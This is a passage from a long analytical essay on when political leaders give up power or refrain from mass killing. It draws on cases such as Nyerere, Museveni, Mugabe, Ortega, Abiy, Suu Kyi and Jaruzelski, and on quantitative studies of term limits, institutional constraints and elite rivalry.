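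Julius Nyerere stepped down in November 1985. Constitutional amendments had introduced a two-term limit the previous year, but it applied only to later presidents. His economic policy had visibly failed, and for years he had refused the International Monetary Fund's loan conditions. His successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, accepted such conditions in 1986. Mwinyi had resigned as home affairs minister in 1977 over the deaths of suspects tortured by the security forces, which a police state would rarely have required him to do.

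Nyerere kept some control, since he remained chairman of the ruling party until 1990. But he did not try to retake the presidency even as his successor dismantled much of his life's work, which is better evidence of his character than the date he left.

Léopold Sédar Senghor, the poet who became Senegal's first president in 1960, resigned at the end of 1980 with more than two years of his term left. He had changed the constitution in 1976 so that the prime minister, his protégé Abdou Diouf, would succeed him automatically, and resigning avoided any risk that voters would choose somebody else. Senghor's rule was milder than that of many neighbours, but he kept an earlier prime minister, Mamadou Dia, in prison from 1962 to 1974, and soldiers and police shot protesters after the election of 1963.

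### Nujoma stopped and Museveni did not

Sam Nujoma led SWAPO, the movement that fought South African rule in Namibia, and became the country's first president in 1990. The constitution allowed two terms. In 1998 his party used its large majority in parliament to allow him alone a third, arguing that an assembly, not the voters, had elected him the first time. He won re-election easily and left office in 2005, aged 75. He had made sure that the party nominated his ally Hifikepunye Pohamba to succeed him, and had sacked Pohamba's main rival from the cabinet days before the nomination vote. He remained party leader until 2007. His successors have kept to the two-term limit.

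Nujoma's record before independence was much worse than his record on leaving office. In the 1980s, SWAPO's security men imprisoned hundreds of its own members in Angola, many of them in pits, on mostly baseless charges of spying. Many never came home, and Nujoma's government refused to investigate.

Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 after a guerrilla war, and around that time he said that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power". He later said he had meant leaders who overstay without elections. In 2001 he promised that his next term would be his last, but in 2005 parliament removed the two-term limit. *The Institutionalization of Political Power in Africa* (Posner and Young, 2007) reports that he lacked the votes for the repeal and used state resources to buy them. According to Scholars Strategy Network, he also bundled the repeal with a return to multiparty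 politics, which his opponents wanted. In 2017 parliament abolished an age cap of 75 that would have barred him from the next election, and in 2019 the Supreme Court upheld the change four to three. In January 2026, at 81, he won a seventh elected term in a vote that the opposition rejected. His son has headed the armed forces since 2024.

Museveni's rule turned deadly before he refused to leave office. From 1996, when he was well within his legal terms, his army forced much of the northern population into squalid camps during the war against the Lord's Resistance Army. A survey by Uganda's health ministry and its partners in 2005 estimated about 1,000 excess deaths a week there, for which the rebels share the blame. The killings most plainly connected with staying in power came later and were fewer, including at least 54 deaths in November 2020 after police arrested the opposition candidate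 Bobi Wine.

Nujoma and Museveni both wanted more time in office and got it. Nujoma's party had several senior figures waiting to succeed him, whereas Museveni's movement depended far more on him. I doubt that principle was the main difference between them.

### How often presidents try to stay, and what stops them

Versteeg and colleagues studied every country whose constitution has limited presidential terms at some point since 2000, except a few very small or unusual ones. Up to August 2018, they found 234 occasions in 106 countries when an incumbent's final term was due to expire, and 60 attempts to get round the limit, or about one in four. They put the share at about a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their terms, and at about half outside the strongest democracies. No incumbent simply ignored the constitution. Forty-six of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first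 won power in democratic elections.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the leader can control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Popular resistance defeated twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds burned the parliament building, and the army then made Blaise Compaoré resign after 27 years in power. In Malawi, an amendment fell three votes short, and a broad alliance that included churches, students and business people defeated a second attempt. In Zambia and Nigeria, the presidents' own parties blocked them. Colombia was the only country where a court blocked the president. Judges there stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and he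 obeyed them although he was very popular. Courts more often helped presidents evade term limits, and they played some part in 30 percent of the successful evasions.

We cannot tell from these numbers how many of the presidents who left did so willingly, because those who expect to fail seldom try to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, whom Versteeg and colleagues count among those who made no attempt, later admitted that he had wanted to stay but knew it would never work.

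Posner and Young traced how 227 African leaders in 46 countries left power between independence and 2005. In the 1960s and 1970s, nearly three-quarters were removed by a coup, a rebellion or an assassination, compared with only 19 percent between 2000 and 2005. Eighteen presidents reached a term limit between 1990 and 2005. Nine stood down, and the other nine tried to stay, six of them successfully. Three of those who stood down (Daniel arap Moi of Kenya, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique and Benjamin Mkapa of Tanzania) had taken first steps towards another term before they saw how strong the opposition was.

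The nine who tried to stay had won their previous elections by a median margin of 41.5 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for those who left. They were younger, with a median age of 60 versus 66, and their countries relied less on foreign aid, at 7.3 percent of national income versus 12.1. None of these differences is statistically significant with so few cases, but Posner and Young used them to make predictions, some of which can now be checked. Popularity and aid have been good predictors. Rwanda's Paul Kagame, who wins by huge margins, stayed on, as did Denis Sassou Nguesso in oil-rich Congo-Brazzaville, while Ellen Johnson Sirleaf left on time in aid-dependent Liberia. Age has been a poor predictor, as Cameroon's Paul Biya had his term limit removed in 2008, when he was 75, and won another term in 2025 at 92.

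*Term Limits* (Posner and Young, 2018) reports that forty of the forty-seven African countries with executive presidents adopted term limits between 1990 and 2018. Citing the same work, the political science site Good Authority reports that most leaders who reached a two-term limit between 1990 and 2015 left office. The trend has weakened since then, and soldiers have overthrown governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon since 2020.

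### Whether the first departure binds the next leader

Thomas Jefferson cited Washington's example in 1805 when he explained why he would retire after eight years, and no president won a third term until Franklin Roosevelt in 1940. But some had tried. Ulysses Grant sought a third nomination in 1880 and his party turned him down, and Theodore Roosevelt ran again in 1912 and lost. After Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom, Americans wrote the limit into the constitution in 1951. The argument has continued even so. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) describes the "Trump 2028" merchandise sold by Donald Trump's company and Trump's hints that he might be open to a third term.

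In Tanzania, Mwinyi, Mkapa and Jakaya Kikwete all left after two terms, but these regular departures did not prevent state violence. The authorities excluded the main opposition candidates from the October 2025 election, and security forces fired on protesters afterward. The United Nations human rights office reported that hundreds had died. Senegal's later presidents were more tempted to stay in office than Tanzania's. Abdoulaye Wade ran for a disputed third term in 2012 and lost, and in 2024 the Constitutional Council overruled Macky Sall's attempt to postpone the election for his successor.

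A founding leader who leaves on time seems to make later leaders more likely to do the same, mainly because their opponents can appeal to the precedent. But the effect of the example is hard to separate from that of the political setting, since a strong party with an orderly succession makes it easier for the first leader to leave and harder for the second to stay.

### Safety and income after office

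A president who expects prison or poverty after leaving has good reason to stay in office. Versteeg and colleagues cite research by Alexandre Debs that found leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment afterwards. The founders discussed here could expect it. Washington had one of the larger estates in Virginia. Senghor retired to Normandy and joined the Académie française. Nyerere and Nujoma each stayed on as leader of a ruling party for some years. Namibia also passed a law on pensions and benefits for former presidents in 2004, just before Nujoma left office. By contrast, within months of Frederick Chiluba leaving office in Zambia, his chosen successor backed a corruption investigation and parliament lifted Chiluba's immunity.

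Since 2007 the Mo Ibrahim Foundation has offered a prize of $5 million to African leaders who were democratically elected, governed well and left office on time. Chissano was the first winner. In most years the foundation has found no winner, which suggests that the money, a small sum to anyone who controls an oil state's revenues, has influenced few leaders' decisions.

Fear of prosecution also links leaving office with restraint, though indirectly. A leader who has ordered killings has more to fear from a successor and so more reason to stay, which makes a leader who leaves willingly somewhat less likely to have ordered any. This link fails when a leader can rely on his successor for protection. Díaz Ordaz's party, for example, stayed in power after he left and sent him to Madrid as ambassador in 1977.

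## Have leaders who once showed restraint later turned to killing?

Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua and Abiy Ahmed of Ethiopia each won praise for making peace or giving up power, and each later presided over the killing of civilians. Comparing a leader with his earlier self, unlike comparing Mandela with Robespierre, holds upbringing, temperament and early convictions constant. If a leader's readiness to use mass violence is the sum of the character he brought to office, the threats and constraints he faces, and the effects of his years in power, then only the last two can explain why it changed.

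That leaves the change in S plus the change in P, which are hard to separate because a leader who has ruled for a long time has also had time to pack the courts. The sum is also too simple if character works like a conditional rule, such as "spare people unless they threaten my position". A leader who followed that rule all his life could still seem to have changed completely once people threatened his position.

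A leader's turn from restraint to killing could have three explanations. The early restraint may have been tactical, in which case records from the time should show that the leader already planned to use force, or was using it where few outsiders would see it. Power may have changed the leader, so that late in his rule he did what he had refused to do earlier in a similar situation. Or the situation may have changed while he stayed the same.

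### Mugabe's two policies

Mugabe spent ten years in Rhodesian prisons and then led ZANU, one of two guerrilla movements that fought white minority rule. Joshua Nkomo led the other, ZAPU. ZANU recruited mainly among the Shona-speaking majority, and ZAPU among Ndebele speakers in the western region of Matabeleland. ZANU won 57 of the 100 seats in the independence election of early 1980.

Many whites expected revenge. In *First speech as Prime Minister in March 1980*, Mugabe promised to protect civil servants' pensions and not to interfere unconstitutionally with property. He put Peter Walls, the general who had commanded the Rhodesian forces against him, in charge of merging the armies. He also asked citizens, black and white, to "forgive and forget". Lord Soames, the departing British governor, praised his spirit of reconciliation (The Herald, *Soames praises spirit of reconciliation*, 1980).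 David Owen, who had dealt with Mugabe as British foreign secretary in the 1970s, had at first been attracted by his "apparent integrity".

A correspondent for The New York Review of Books was less sure and called Mugabe an enigma. One morning in October 1980 Mugabe praised reconciliation to university students. That afternoon he sat impassively at a rally while one of his guerrilla commanders led the crowd in chanting "Down with Nkomo". His party was also taking over the radio, the trade unions and the security police. These were public warning signs, but they concerned ZAPU, and foreigners were judging Mugabe mainly by how he treated whites.

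The historian Stuart Doran argues in *Gukurahundi Origins* (2017) that Mugabe pursued both reconciliation with whites and deliberate provocation of ZAPU from the start. Doran writes that the aim was a one-party state within about five to seven years. South African intelligence files record Mugabe telling a member of ZANU's central committee in October 1980 that he wanted civil war as soon as possible so that he could defeat Nkomo militarily. The committee member was a South African informer, and South Africa was trying to turn ZANU and ZAPU against each other, so this evidence needs support from other sources.

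In October 1980, Mugabe signed an agreement for North Korea to train a new army brigade, which he said would deal with dissidents. *Breaking the Silence, Building True Peace* (1999), a summary by the Catholic Commission for Justice and Peace and the Legal Resources Foundation of research that drew on more than a thousand people's testimony, says there was very little unrest at the time. British diplomats, who liked Mugabe, also reported that year that his party, ZANU, was causing most of the tension.

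The new unit, the Fifth Brigade, entered Matabeleland North in late January 1983. Within weeks it had killed more than 2,000 civilians, many of them in public executions before their families and neighbours. On 5 March soldiers shot 62 young men and women on a riverbank, seven of whom survived. In early 1984 the brigade moved to Matabeleland South, where the government cut off food in the third year of a drought. The Catholic Commission for Justice and Peace and Legal Resources Foundation estimate that the area had 400,000 civilians and at most 200 armed dissidents. Soldiers also held thousands of people in camps and tortured them. The violence ended only in December 1987, when Nkomo agreed to merge ZAPU into the ruling party.

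Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Amnesty International reported in 1997 that the full version of the church and lawyers' study estimated more than 3,000 extrajudicial executions. The true total is probably far higher, since the interviewers covered only two districts in detail. *The Matabeleland Massacres* (Cameron 2017) cites the forensic anthropologist Shari Eppel's range of 10,000 to 20,000. Nkomo suggested the upper figure during the killings. All these estimates exceed Perkoski and Chenoweth's threshold of 1,000.

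### Who gave the order, and against what threat

The Fifth Brigade answered to Mugabe, not to the normal army command. Doran's *New documents allege Mugabe’s complicity in 1980s massacres* describes two statements that implicate him more directly. Sydney Sekeramayi, the minister responsible for defence, reportedly told a colleague that the brigade was acting on Mugabe's "explicit orders". Another senior member of ZANU said the central committee had decided that there had to be a massacre. Both statements are second-hand, as a ZAPU minister relayed them to Australian diplomats.

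The American ambassador, Robert Keeley, guessed in a cable quoted in *Gukurahundi and Zimbabwe's Place in the 1980s Cold War* (Scarnecchia 2023) that Mugabe had approved a drive against dissidents without fully understanding how the brigade would treat civilians. Even if Keeley was right about January, Mugabe could not have remained ignorant for long. The Catholic bishop of Matabeleland wrote to him on 12 February about the murder of men, women and children, and church officials showed him evidence in person in March. In April he publicly denied the atrocities but said of the troops, "We don't differentiate when we fight", explaining that they could not tell who was a dissident. The mass killings stopped that month after the protests, which suggests that the government could control the brigade when it wanted to, but it then sent the same brigade into Matabeleland South.

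Mugabe faced real threats. South African agents blew up an arsenal and his party's headquarters in 1981 and destroyed much of his air force in 1982. Gunmen attacked his residence in June 1982, and dissidents kidnapped and killed six foreign tourists the next month. But the dissidents never numbered more than 400, and two treason trials failed to show that ZAPU was directing them. Britain's high commissioner, Robin Byatt, wrote in April 1983 that the dissidents did not threaten the government's existence and that Mugabe overestimated the danger.

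Mugabe also had gentler options. According to Keeley, Zimbabwe's intelligence service had recommended a political settlement with more troops in the region and advised against military operations. Nkomo was still discussing a merger of the parties that January. Mugabe does badly on the test suggested in the Econlib post, which is whether a leader looks for a less bloody way. In March 1983 he told a British general that sending the brigade had been "a humanitarian action".

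The soldiers mostly left whites alone. According to Scarnecchia, a British officer took this as a strong sign that the killings were controlled, because undisciplined troops would have abused some whites too. It also means that Mugabe was still following the policy he announced in 1980 of reconciling with whites, whose skills and foreign friends he needed, while his soldiers killed Ndebele villagers. His supporters did not begin seizing white-owned farms on a large scale until 2000, after he lost a referendum and faced a serious new opposition party. They killed several farmers and a larger number of black opposition supporters.

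British diplomats were slow to revise their opinion of Mugabe even after the killings began. Cameron argues that they consistently played down the scale of the atrocities to protect British investments, the white population and Britain's influence in southern Africa. Observers with something to lose may be particularly bad at noticing when a leader they have praised turns to violence.

### Ortega in 1990 and 2018

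Daniel Ortega led the Sandinistas, the left-wing movement that overthrew Nicaragua's dictatorship in 1979. He lost the February 1990 presidential election to Violeta Chamorro by about 55 percent to 41, conceded the next morning and handed over the presidency in April. Observers from the United Nations, the Organization of American States and former US president Jimmy Carter's group had watched the campaign and the count. Many concluded that the Sandinistas had become an ordinary democratic party. They had good evidence, since a revolutionary government with an obedient army had given up the presidency.

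They paid less attention to what Ortega kept. His brother Humberto remained head of the army until 1995, and in the weeks before the handover the Sandinistas transferred houses, land and businesses to their own people. Ortega told his supporters that they would "govern from below", and they did so through strikes and street protests. He also had strong reasons to leave. The economy had collapsed, Soviet aid was shrinking, and the United States was still supporting the Contras, rebels whose war against the Sandinistas had killed tens of thousands. His first government had also forcibly moved thousands of Miskito people from their villages on the Honduran border in 1982, and soldiers had killed some Miskito prisoners.

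Ortega returned to office in January 2007 after winning 38 percent of the vote, which was enough for a first-round victory because an earlier deal with a conservative rival had lowered the threshold. Judges loyal to him set aside the constitution's ban on re-election in 2009, and his party's deputies removed the ban altogether in 2014. A law passed that year strengthened his direct control of the police. In 2016 the courts stripped the main opposition party's leader of control of the party, and Ortega's wife, Rosario Murillo, became vice-president the following January. By 2018 he shared power mainly with her, rather than with eight other Sandinista commanders as he had in the 1980s.

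In April 2018, protests over pension cuts turned into a national uprising against Ortega. He withdrew the cuts within days and accepted talks chaired by Catholic bishops. But when protesters demanded his resignation, police and masked gunmen cleared their barricades by force. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has counted 355 deaths, including more than twenty police officers. The United Nations human rights office counted over 300 in the first four months. A group of independent experts, set up under an agreement with the government, examined 109 deaths from the first six weeks and found that gunfire had caused at least 95. The group concluded that the state had committed crimes against humanity. The government expelled the experts before they could present their report in Nicaragua.

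The repression falls short of mass killing by any threshold used so far, but it shows that Ortega was willing to have demonstrators shot to stay in office. In 1990 he could expect to lead a large opposition party with his brother in charge of the army. In 2018 he had no comparable protection, and he and his family risked prison and the loss of their businesses if he lost power. He might therefore have been following the same rule both times, giving up power only when it was safe to do so. Eleven more years of deference may also have made him less able to tolerate losing, but the two situations differ too much to test this.

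### Abiy's prize and the war in Tigray

Abiy Ahmed became prime minister of Ethiopia in April 2018. He freed thousands of political prisoners, invited banned groups home and, in July, declared an end to the twenty-year state of war with Eritrea. When several hundred soldiers, many of them armed, marched to his office that October to demand better pay, he did push-ups with them and sent them away. He later told parliament that some of them had wanted to kill him. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave him the Peace Prize in 2019, mainly for his efforts to make peace with Eritrea. It acknowledged that some would think the prize premature but said his efforts needed encouragement. In his Nobel lecture Abiy, who had served in the border war, called war "the epitome of hell for all involved".

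Eleven months later Abiy was fighting a war in the northern region of Tigray. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had dominated the federal government until 2018, still ran the region. Abiy postponed national elections because of the pandemic, and Tigray defied him by holding its own. On the night of 3 November 2020 TPLF forces attacked federal army bases in Tigray, and Abiy ordered an offensive. Eritrean soldiers fought on his side and killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum, while his government denied for months that they were in the country. For much of the war the federal government kept most food, medicine and fuel out of Tigray. In 2022 United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe it was using starvation as a method of warfare. They also accused Tigrayan forces of war crimes. The fighting in Tigray largely ended with a peace agreement in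 November 2022. There is no reliable count of the dead, but many estimates run into the hundreds of thousands, including people who died of hunger or lack of medical care.

The Nobel committee had good evidence that Abiy could make peace with a foreign dictator, but little about how he would treat a domestic rival who refused to submit. Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki, also regarded the TPLF as an enemy, and the border crossings had closed again within months of the peace declaration. Some Tigrayans therefore believe that Abiy and Isaias made peace to prepare for war. Their later alliance is consistent with this, but no public record from 2018 shows such a plan.

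Abiy's reversal fits a change of situation better than Mugabe's does, because Abiy faced an armed attack on his own army and Mugabe faced no such attack in Matabeleland. The attack explains why Abiy fought but not why his government starved Tigray, and his early record contains almost no evidence of whether he would do that. He announced victory after less than four weeks, when his troops took Tigray's capital. The blockade tightened after they lost the city in June 2021, so his government's worst policy may have grown out of an expectation of easy success.

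### Suu Kyi and the army she did not command

Aung San Suu Kyi spent almost fifteen years under house arrest for opposing Myanmar's military government, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1991. In an essay published that year, she wrote that "it is not power that corrupts but fear". Her admirers had excellent evidence of her courage and commitment to nonviolence. But she had never held office or commanded an army, so they had no evidence of how she would use power.

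Her party won the 2015 election, and in 2016 she became state counsellor, in effect the head of the civilian government. She still did not command the army. The constitution the generals had written in 2008 let the commander-in-chief choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The army also appointed a quarter of parliament, enough to block any constitutional amendment. In August 2017 militants from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west, attacked police posts. The army responded by burning villages, raping women and killing civilians, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that at least 6,700 people had died from violence in the first month.

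Suu Kyi therefore fails the test of means, so her case cannot show that a restrained leader turned to ordering killings, but it can show whether she used the powers she did have to limit them. Her government refused to let United Nations investigators into the country, and her office dismissed reports of rape as fake. She defended the conviction of two Reuters journalists who had uncovered a massacre. In December 2019 she went to the International Court of Justice in The Hague to answer a charge of genocide against Myanmar. She conceded that soldiers might have used disproportionate force, but called the case incomplete and misleading. The United Nations investigators had concluded in 2018 that the civilian authorities contributed to the crimes through "their acts and omissions".

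Her defenders reply that condemning the generals would have provoked a coup and ended the country's progress towards democracy. This was a reasonable fear, and the army did overthrow and arrest her in February 2021. But fear of a coup explains her silence better than it explains her trip to The Hague. There were also warning signs before she took office. After violence against the Rohingya in 2012 she avoided taking their side, and in early 2013 she told the BBC that she was fond of the army, which her father had founded. Many admirers assumed she was being careful before an election and would speak up once she had won, but she stayed silent after taking office.

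### Jaruzelski's reversal in the other direction

General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the communist ruler of Poland, imposed martial law on 13 December 1981 to crush Solidarity. His government interned about 10,000 people, and police killed nine striking miners at the Wujek colliery. A parliamentary commission later examined 122 suspicious deaths from the 1980s and blamed police and security officers for 88 of them. Jaruzelski had also been defence minister in 1970, when troops shot dead about forty workers on the Baltic coast. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called him a Russian general in a Polish uniform. In 1981 few Poles in the opposition would have expected him to share power.

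In January 1989, after two waves of strikes, Jaruzelski and three colleagues threatened to resign unless the party's central committee agreed to talks on legalising Solidarity. The talks produced the partly free elections of June 1989, which the communists lost badly. Jaruzelski still had the army and police he had used to impose martial law, but he accepted the result. He became president that July by a single vote, appointed a prime minister from Solidarity, and left office in December 1990.

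Weinberger was right about Jaruzelski's loyalty to Moscow, but he missed how much Jaruzelski's conduct depended on what Moscow wanted. In 1981 Soviet leaders were pressing him hard to crush Solidarity, but by 1989 Gorbachev was encouraging compromise. Jaruzelski always said he chose martial law as a lesser evil to prevent a Soviet invasion. Kramer has published notes by a Soviet officer which suggest that Jaruzelski asked for Soviet troops in case martial law failed, and that Moscow refused. Jaruzelski denied this. If the notes are accurate, his excuse for 1981 is much weaker, although the Soviet pressure was still real.

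Jaruzelski may have learned from martial law, which had broken the strikes but had not repaired the economy or made the party more popular. By 1988 another crackdown offered little. He had also expected his party to win more seats than it did, so he did not knowingly negotiate his own defeat. But eight years as ruler had not made him more violent.

### Which account fits

Mugabe is the clearest case of tactical restraint, but he showed it towards only one of his two enemies. Ortega's acceptance of defeat was at least partly tactical, although he did give up the presidency and spent sixteen years out of it. Circumstances explain most of Jaruzelski's change and much of Abiy's. Suu Kyi gained office without gaining command of the army, and her attitude to the Rohingya seems to have changed little. None of the five clearly shows power changing a person's character, though Ortega is the most likely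 candidate. Power may still have this effect, and psychologists have tested the idea in experiments, but comparing a leader's conduct at two dates is a poor way to detect it.

In the first four cases, observers judged the leader by how he or she treated people other than the later victims. They looked at Mugabe's treatment of whites, Ortega's of a US-backed moderate opponent, Abiy's of Eritrea and Suu Kyi's of her jailers. The later victims were, respectively, Ndebele villagers, students at barricades, Tigrayans and Rohingya. George Washington's record of restraint similarly does not extend to the Iroquois.

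Warning signs are easy to find once we know how a story ended. If Mandela had turned to mass violence in 1995, biographies would now quote his remark about "animals" at Boipatong as a missed early warning. To judge how accurate screening for such signs would be, we need to know how common they are among leaders who stayed restrained, not only among those who turned to killing.

These cases also cannot show how often reversal happens, because each was included for having reversed. Three reversals would be far more worrying among six restrained leaders than among three hundred. To find the rate, someone would have to list every leader who passed up violence early on, without looking at what came next, and then follow them all. Kim's evidence of killings late in revolutionary leaders' rule suggests that such reversals are not freak events, but the data do not record which of those leaders had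 earlier refused a chance to kill.

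## How much was due to institutions and circumstances?

Changed circumstances explain so much about Jaruzelski and Abiy that a sceptic could say institutions and circumstances explain nearly all restraint, because leaders hold back when killing would do them more harm than good. On this view, Gorbachev and Mandela were ordinary politicians who stood to lose more than they gained from a massacre, and we could learn little from their records about whom to trust with power.

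### What a leader weighs

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to order soldiers to fire on a crowd that could bring him down. If they obey, he gains G, the value to him of crushing the crowd rather than giving way. But his colleagues, a court or a group of officers may then remove him, with probability r and at a cost to him of L. Foreign governments may punish him, at a cost of F, and lost trade and investment may cost him E. If the soldiers refuse, he suffers a loss D, which is usually large because everyone can now see that he has lost control of them. With p as the probability that they obey, he does better by giving the order when

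p(G − rL − F − E) > (1 − p)D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 100, L is 200, the chance of removal is one in ten, and F and E are 15 each. An order that the soldiers obey is then worth 100 − 20 − 15 − 15 = 50 to the leader. If D is 200, he breaks even when p is 0.8. When p is 0.9, he expects to gain 45 and lose 20, so he gives the order. When p is 0.7, he expects to gain 35 and lose 60, so he holds back. A leader can therefore switch from massacre to restraint because a few regiments look unreliable, without any change in his values.

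Any aversion the leader has to killing also counts against a massacre inside the bracket, and if it exceeded 50, he would refuse even if the army were certain to obey. His values also affect G, because a massacre that ends a reform programme is worth less to someone who cares about the reforms than to someone who only wants to stay in office. But observers see only his decision, and he could refuse either because of a strong conscience or because the army might not obey.

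### What courts, parties and armies change

Courts raise the chance that a leader will be punished for a massacre, and they give officers a legal reason to refuse an order. They can also lower G, because a leader who expects a fair trial and a pension after losing power has less to gain from using violence against a crowd than one who expects a firing squad.

A ruling party's power to remove its leader restrains him from mass violence only if the party is more opposed to killing than he is. A party that wants a crackdown can use the same power against a leader who refuses to order one.

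Armies matter mainly through p. A leader whose soldiers and officials were machines might have much less reason to worry about disobedience.

Mass killing is risky for a leader even when the army obeys, so it needs explaining more than restraint does. Ordinary repression punishes people for what they do, so they can protect themselves by submitting. Van der Maat points out that killing people for belonging to a group removes this protection and gives the victims good reason to fight. It can also weaken the army and send refugees across the border, which may bring in a foreign army, as happened in Cambodia.

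### Do constraints reduce mass killing?

Elections and limits on the executive often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. In *Rulers as Mass Murderers*, Gates and Aydin (2006) separately measured how widely people take part in politics, how open the competition for the top job is, and how tightly other bodies constrain whoever holds it. They measured constraints with an index based on "veto players", the people or bodies whose agreement a government needs before it can change policy. They compared these measures with Harff's list of genocides and politicides and with a broader list by the political scientist R. J. Rummel.

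Governments facing more constraints were less likely to commit mass killings. Wide participation and open competition for office had no detectable association with mass killing. In their later work, Gates and Aydin reported that participation alone increased the risk, so its effect seems to depend on the analysis. The result for constraints is the same in both.

Larger security forces could make genocide easier, but they could also make it less likely by protecting the public and keeping a weak state from collapsing. *To Kill or to Protect*, a study of state failures, found that the effect of larger forces on genocide risk depends on how constrained the executive is. This fits the model, because a strong army raises p for every leader, but only some leaders face much risk of removal.

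None of this proves that constraints prevent killing. A leader who plans to kill may weaken the courts first, in which case their weakness is partly a result of his intentions. Gates and Aydin used a random-effects model, which allows for lasting differences between countries but assumes they are unrelated to the institutions being tested. That is a strong assumption, since stable and prosperous countries tend to have both better courts and fewer reasons for mass violence. Kim also found that revolutionary leaders remained more dangerous after controlling for constraints, so constraints leave a good deal unexplained.

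### When powerful colleagues increase the danger

Van der Maat's work on elite rivalry complicates the idea that a leader is safer when other powerful people surround him. He studied nondemocratic countries between 1950 and 2004 and set the threshold for mass violence at 10,000 deaths a year. In twelve cases the killing was not part of a campaign against guerrillas. He used coups, failed coups, and alleged or rumoured plots as signs of elite rivalry.

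| Previous year | Country-years | Killings begun | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of elite rivalry | 292 | 6 | 2.05% |
| No such signs | 2,272 | 6 | 0.26% |

In van der Maat's account, when a leader can't safely attack his rivals directly, he attacks a different group of civilians. He arms militias that owe their loot and status to him. Local officials must then help with the killing or oppose it, which reveals which of them are loyal and lets him replace the rest. Once his rivals have lost their local supporters, he can purge them. Leaders purged important rivals in half of the years when this kind of killing was under way, compared with 13 percent of other years.

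Twelve cases are very few, and a leader who is planning a purge has a motive to invent a plot. Some of the rumours may have been an early step in the violence rather than its cause. Van der Maat partly answers this with a second measure, which estimates the risk of a real coup attempt from factors such as the leader's time in office. It gives a similar result. Even so, 286 of the 292 years with signs of rivalry led to no such killing. His later book includes a chapter on Ivory Coast as a case of rivalry and ideology without mass killing.

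These findings are compatible with those of Gates and Aydin because a veto player can outvote a leader, whereas a rival in a dictatorship may have to kill or imprison him. Dividing power among several people therefore reduces the danger only if those who lose an argument at the top can expect to live. If losing can mean death, powerful colleagues raise G, because killing becomes a way to survive.

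### Does it matter who the leader is?

If constraints decided everything, replacing one leader with another would change little. This is hard to test because leaders usually leave for reasons connected with the state of the country. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

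Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than chance would predict. Their main statistic was

J = (1/Z) Σ (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T)

Z is the number of deaths, PRE and POST are average growth before and after each death, σ² is the ordinary yearly variance of growth in that country, and T is five years. If leaders made no difference, J should be close to 1. J was 1.31 (p = 0.057), and a second test based on ranks gave a p-value of 0.017. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader who is one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

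The effect came from the autocracies. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which was statistically significant, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found the strongest effect where there were no political parties and no effect where there were parties. These groups are small, so the failure to find an effect in some of them may only reflect a lack of data.

One of the 57 was Samora Machel, the first president of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under him. Under Joaquim Chissano, from the same party, it grew by 2.4 percent a year, and Chissano made peace with the rebels. But the Cold War was also ending, and Chissano may have had options that Machel lacked.

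Economic growth is very different from mass killing. Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict after leaders' deaths, but wars are rare, and they warn that their sample may be too small to detect an effect. Their conflict data also count deaths in battle, so a massacre of unarmed people might not appear in them. Still, a leader can stop a massacre with one decision, whereas growth depends on millions of people. It would be surprising if an autocrat could change growth but made no difference to killing.

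No Soviet leader is in the sample, but Konstantin Chernenko's death in March 1985 was the same kind of event. It allowed the Politburo to appoint Gorbachev. If Kramer is right that Gorbachev's hardline competitors would have used force in Eastern Europe, the choice of successor mattered greatly, even though all the candidates would have inherited the same party and army.

### Leipzig on 9 October 1989

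Some restraint comes from people far below the leader. In October 1989 Honecker still hoped for a crackdown in East Germany, and his government had the forces to carry one out in Leipzig, where opponents marched every Monday after peace prayers in the city's churches.

On Friday 6 October the local newspaper printed a letter from the commander of a factory militia making clear that his men were ready for violence. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, an online history, the letter had been written to order. Protests broke out across the country the next day, the fortieth anniversary of the East German state. *October 9, 1989*, an account by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig's former secret police headquarters, describes forces standing ready at the central station on Monday to break up the march. About 8,000 of them were in the city, and the government had openly threatened to shoot. Hospitals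 called in staff for the night, cleared wards and prepared extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. Many people expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier.

That afternoon Kurt Masur, the conductor of the Gewandhaus orchestra, met three secretaries of the district Communist Party at his home. A theologian, Peter Zimmermann, and a cabaret performer, Bernd-Lutz Lange, joined them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Masur warned that shooting into the crowd could start a civil war. By 4:30 the six had agreed on a statement that promised dialogue and asked for calm. Local radio broadcast it, and clergy read it in the churches. Civil rights activists had separately printed 30,000 leaflets asking the marchers and the security forces to avoid violence.

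About 70,000 people then set off around the city's ring road, chanting "No violence". The police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, saw that the marchers far outnumbered his men and suggested a retreat. Helmut Hackenberg, who was standing in for the district's sick party leader, could not reach Honecker by telephone. He himself cancelled the order to break up the march, and the forces withdrew at 6:35 p.m.

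Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the national leadership and replaced Honecker nine days later, claimed credit for the peaceful outcome. By that December, the Los Angeles Times was describing his role as disputed. In the usual account, Krenz phoned to give his approval only after the marchers had passed the station.

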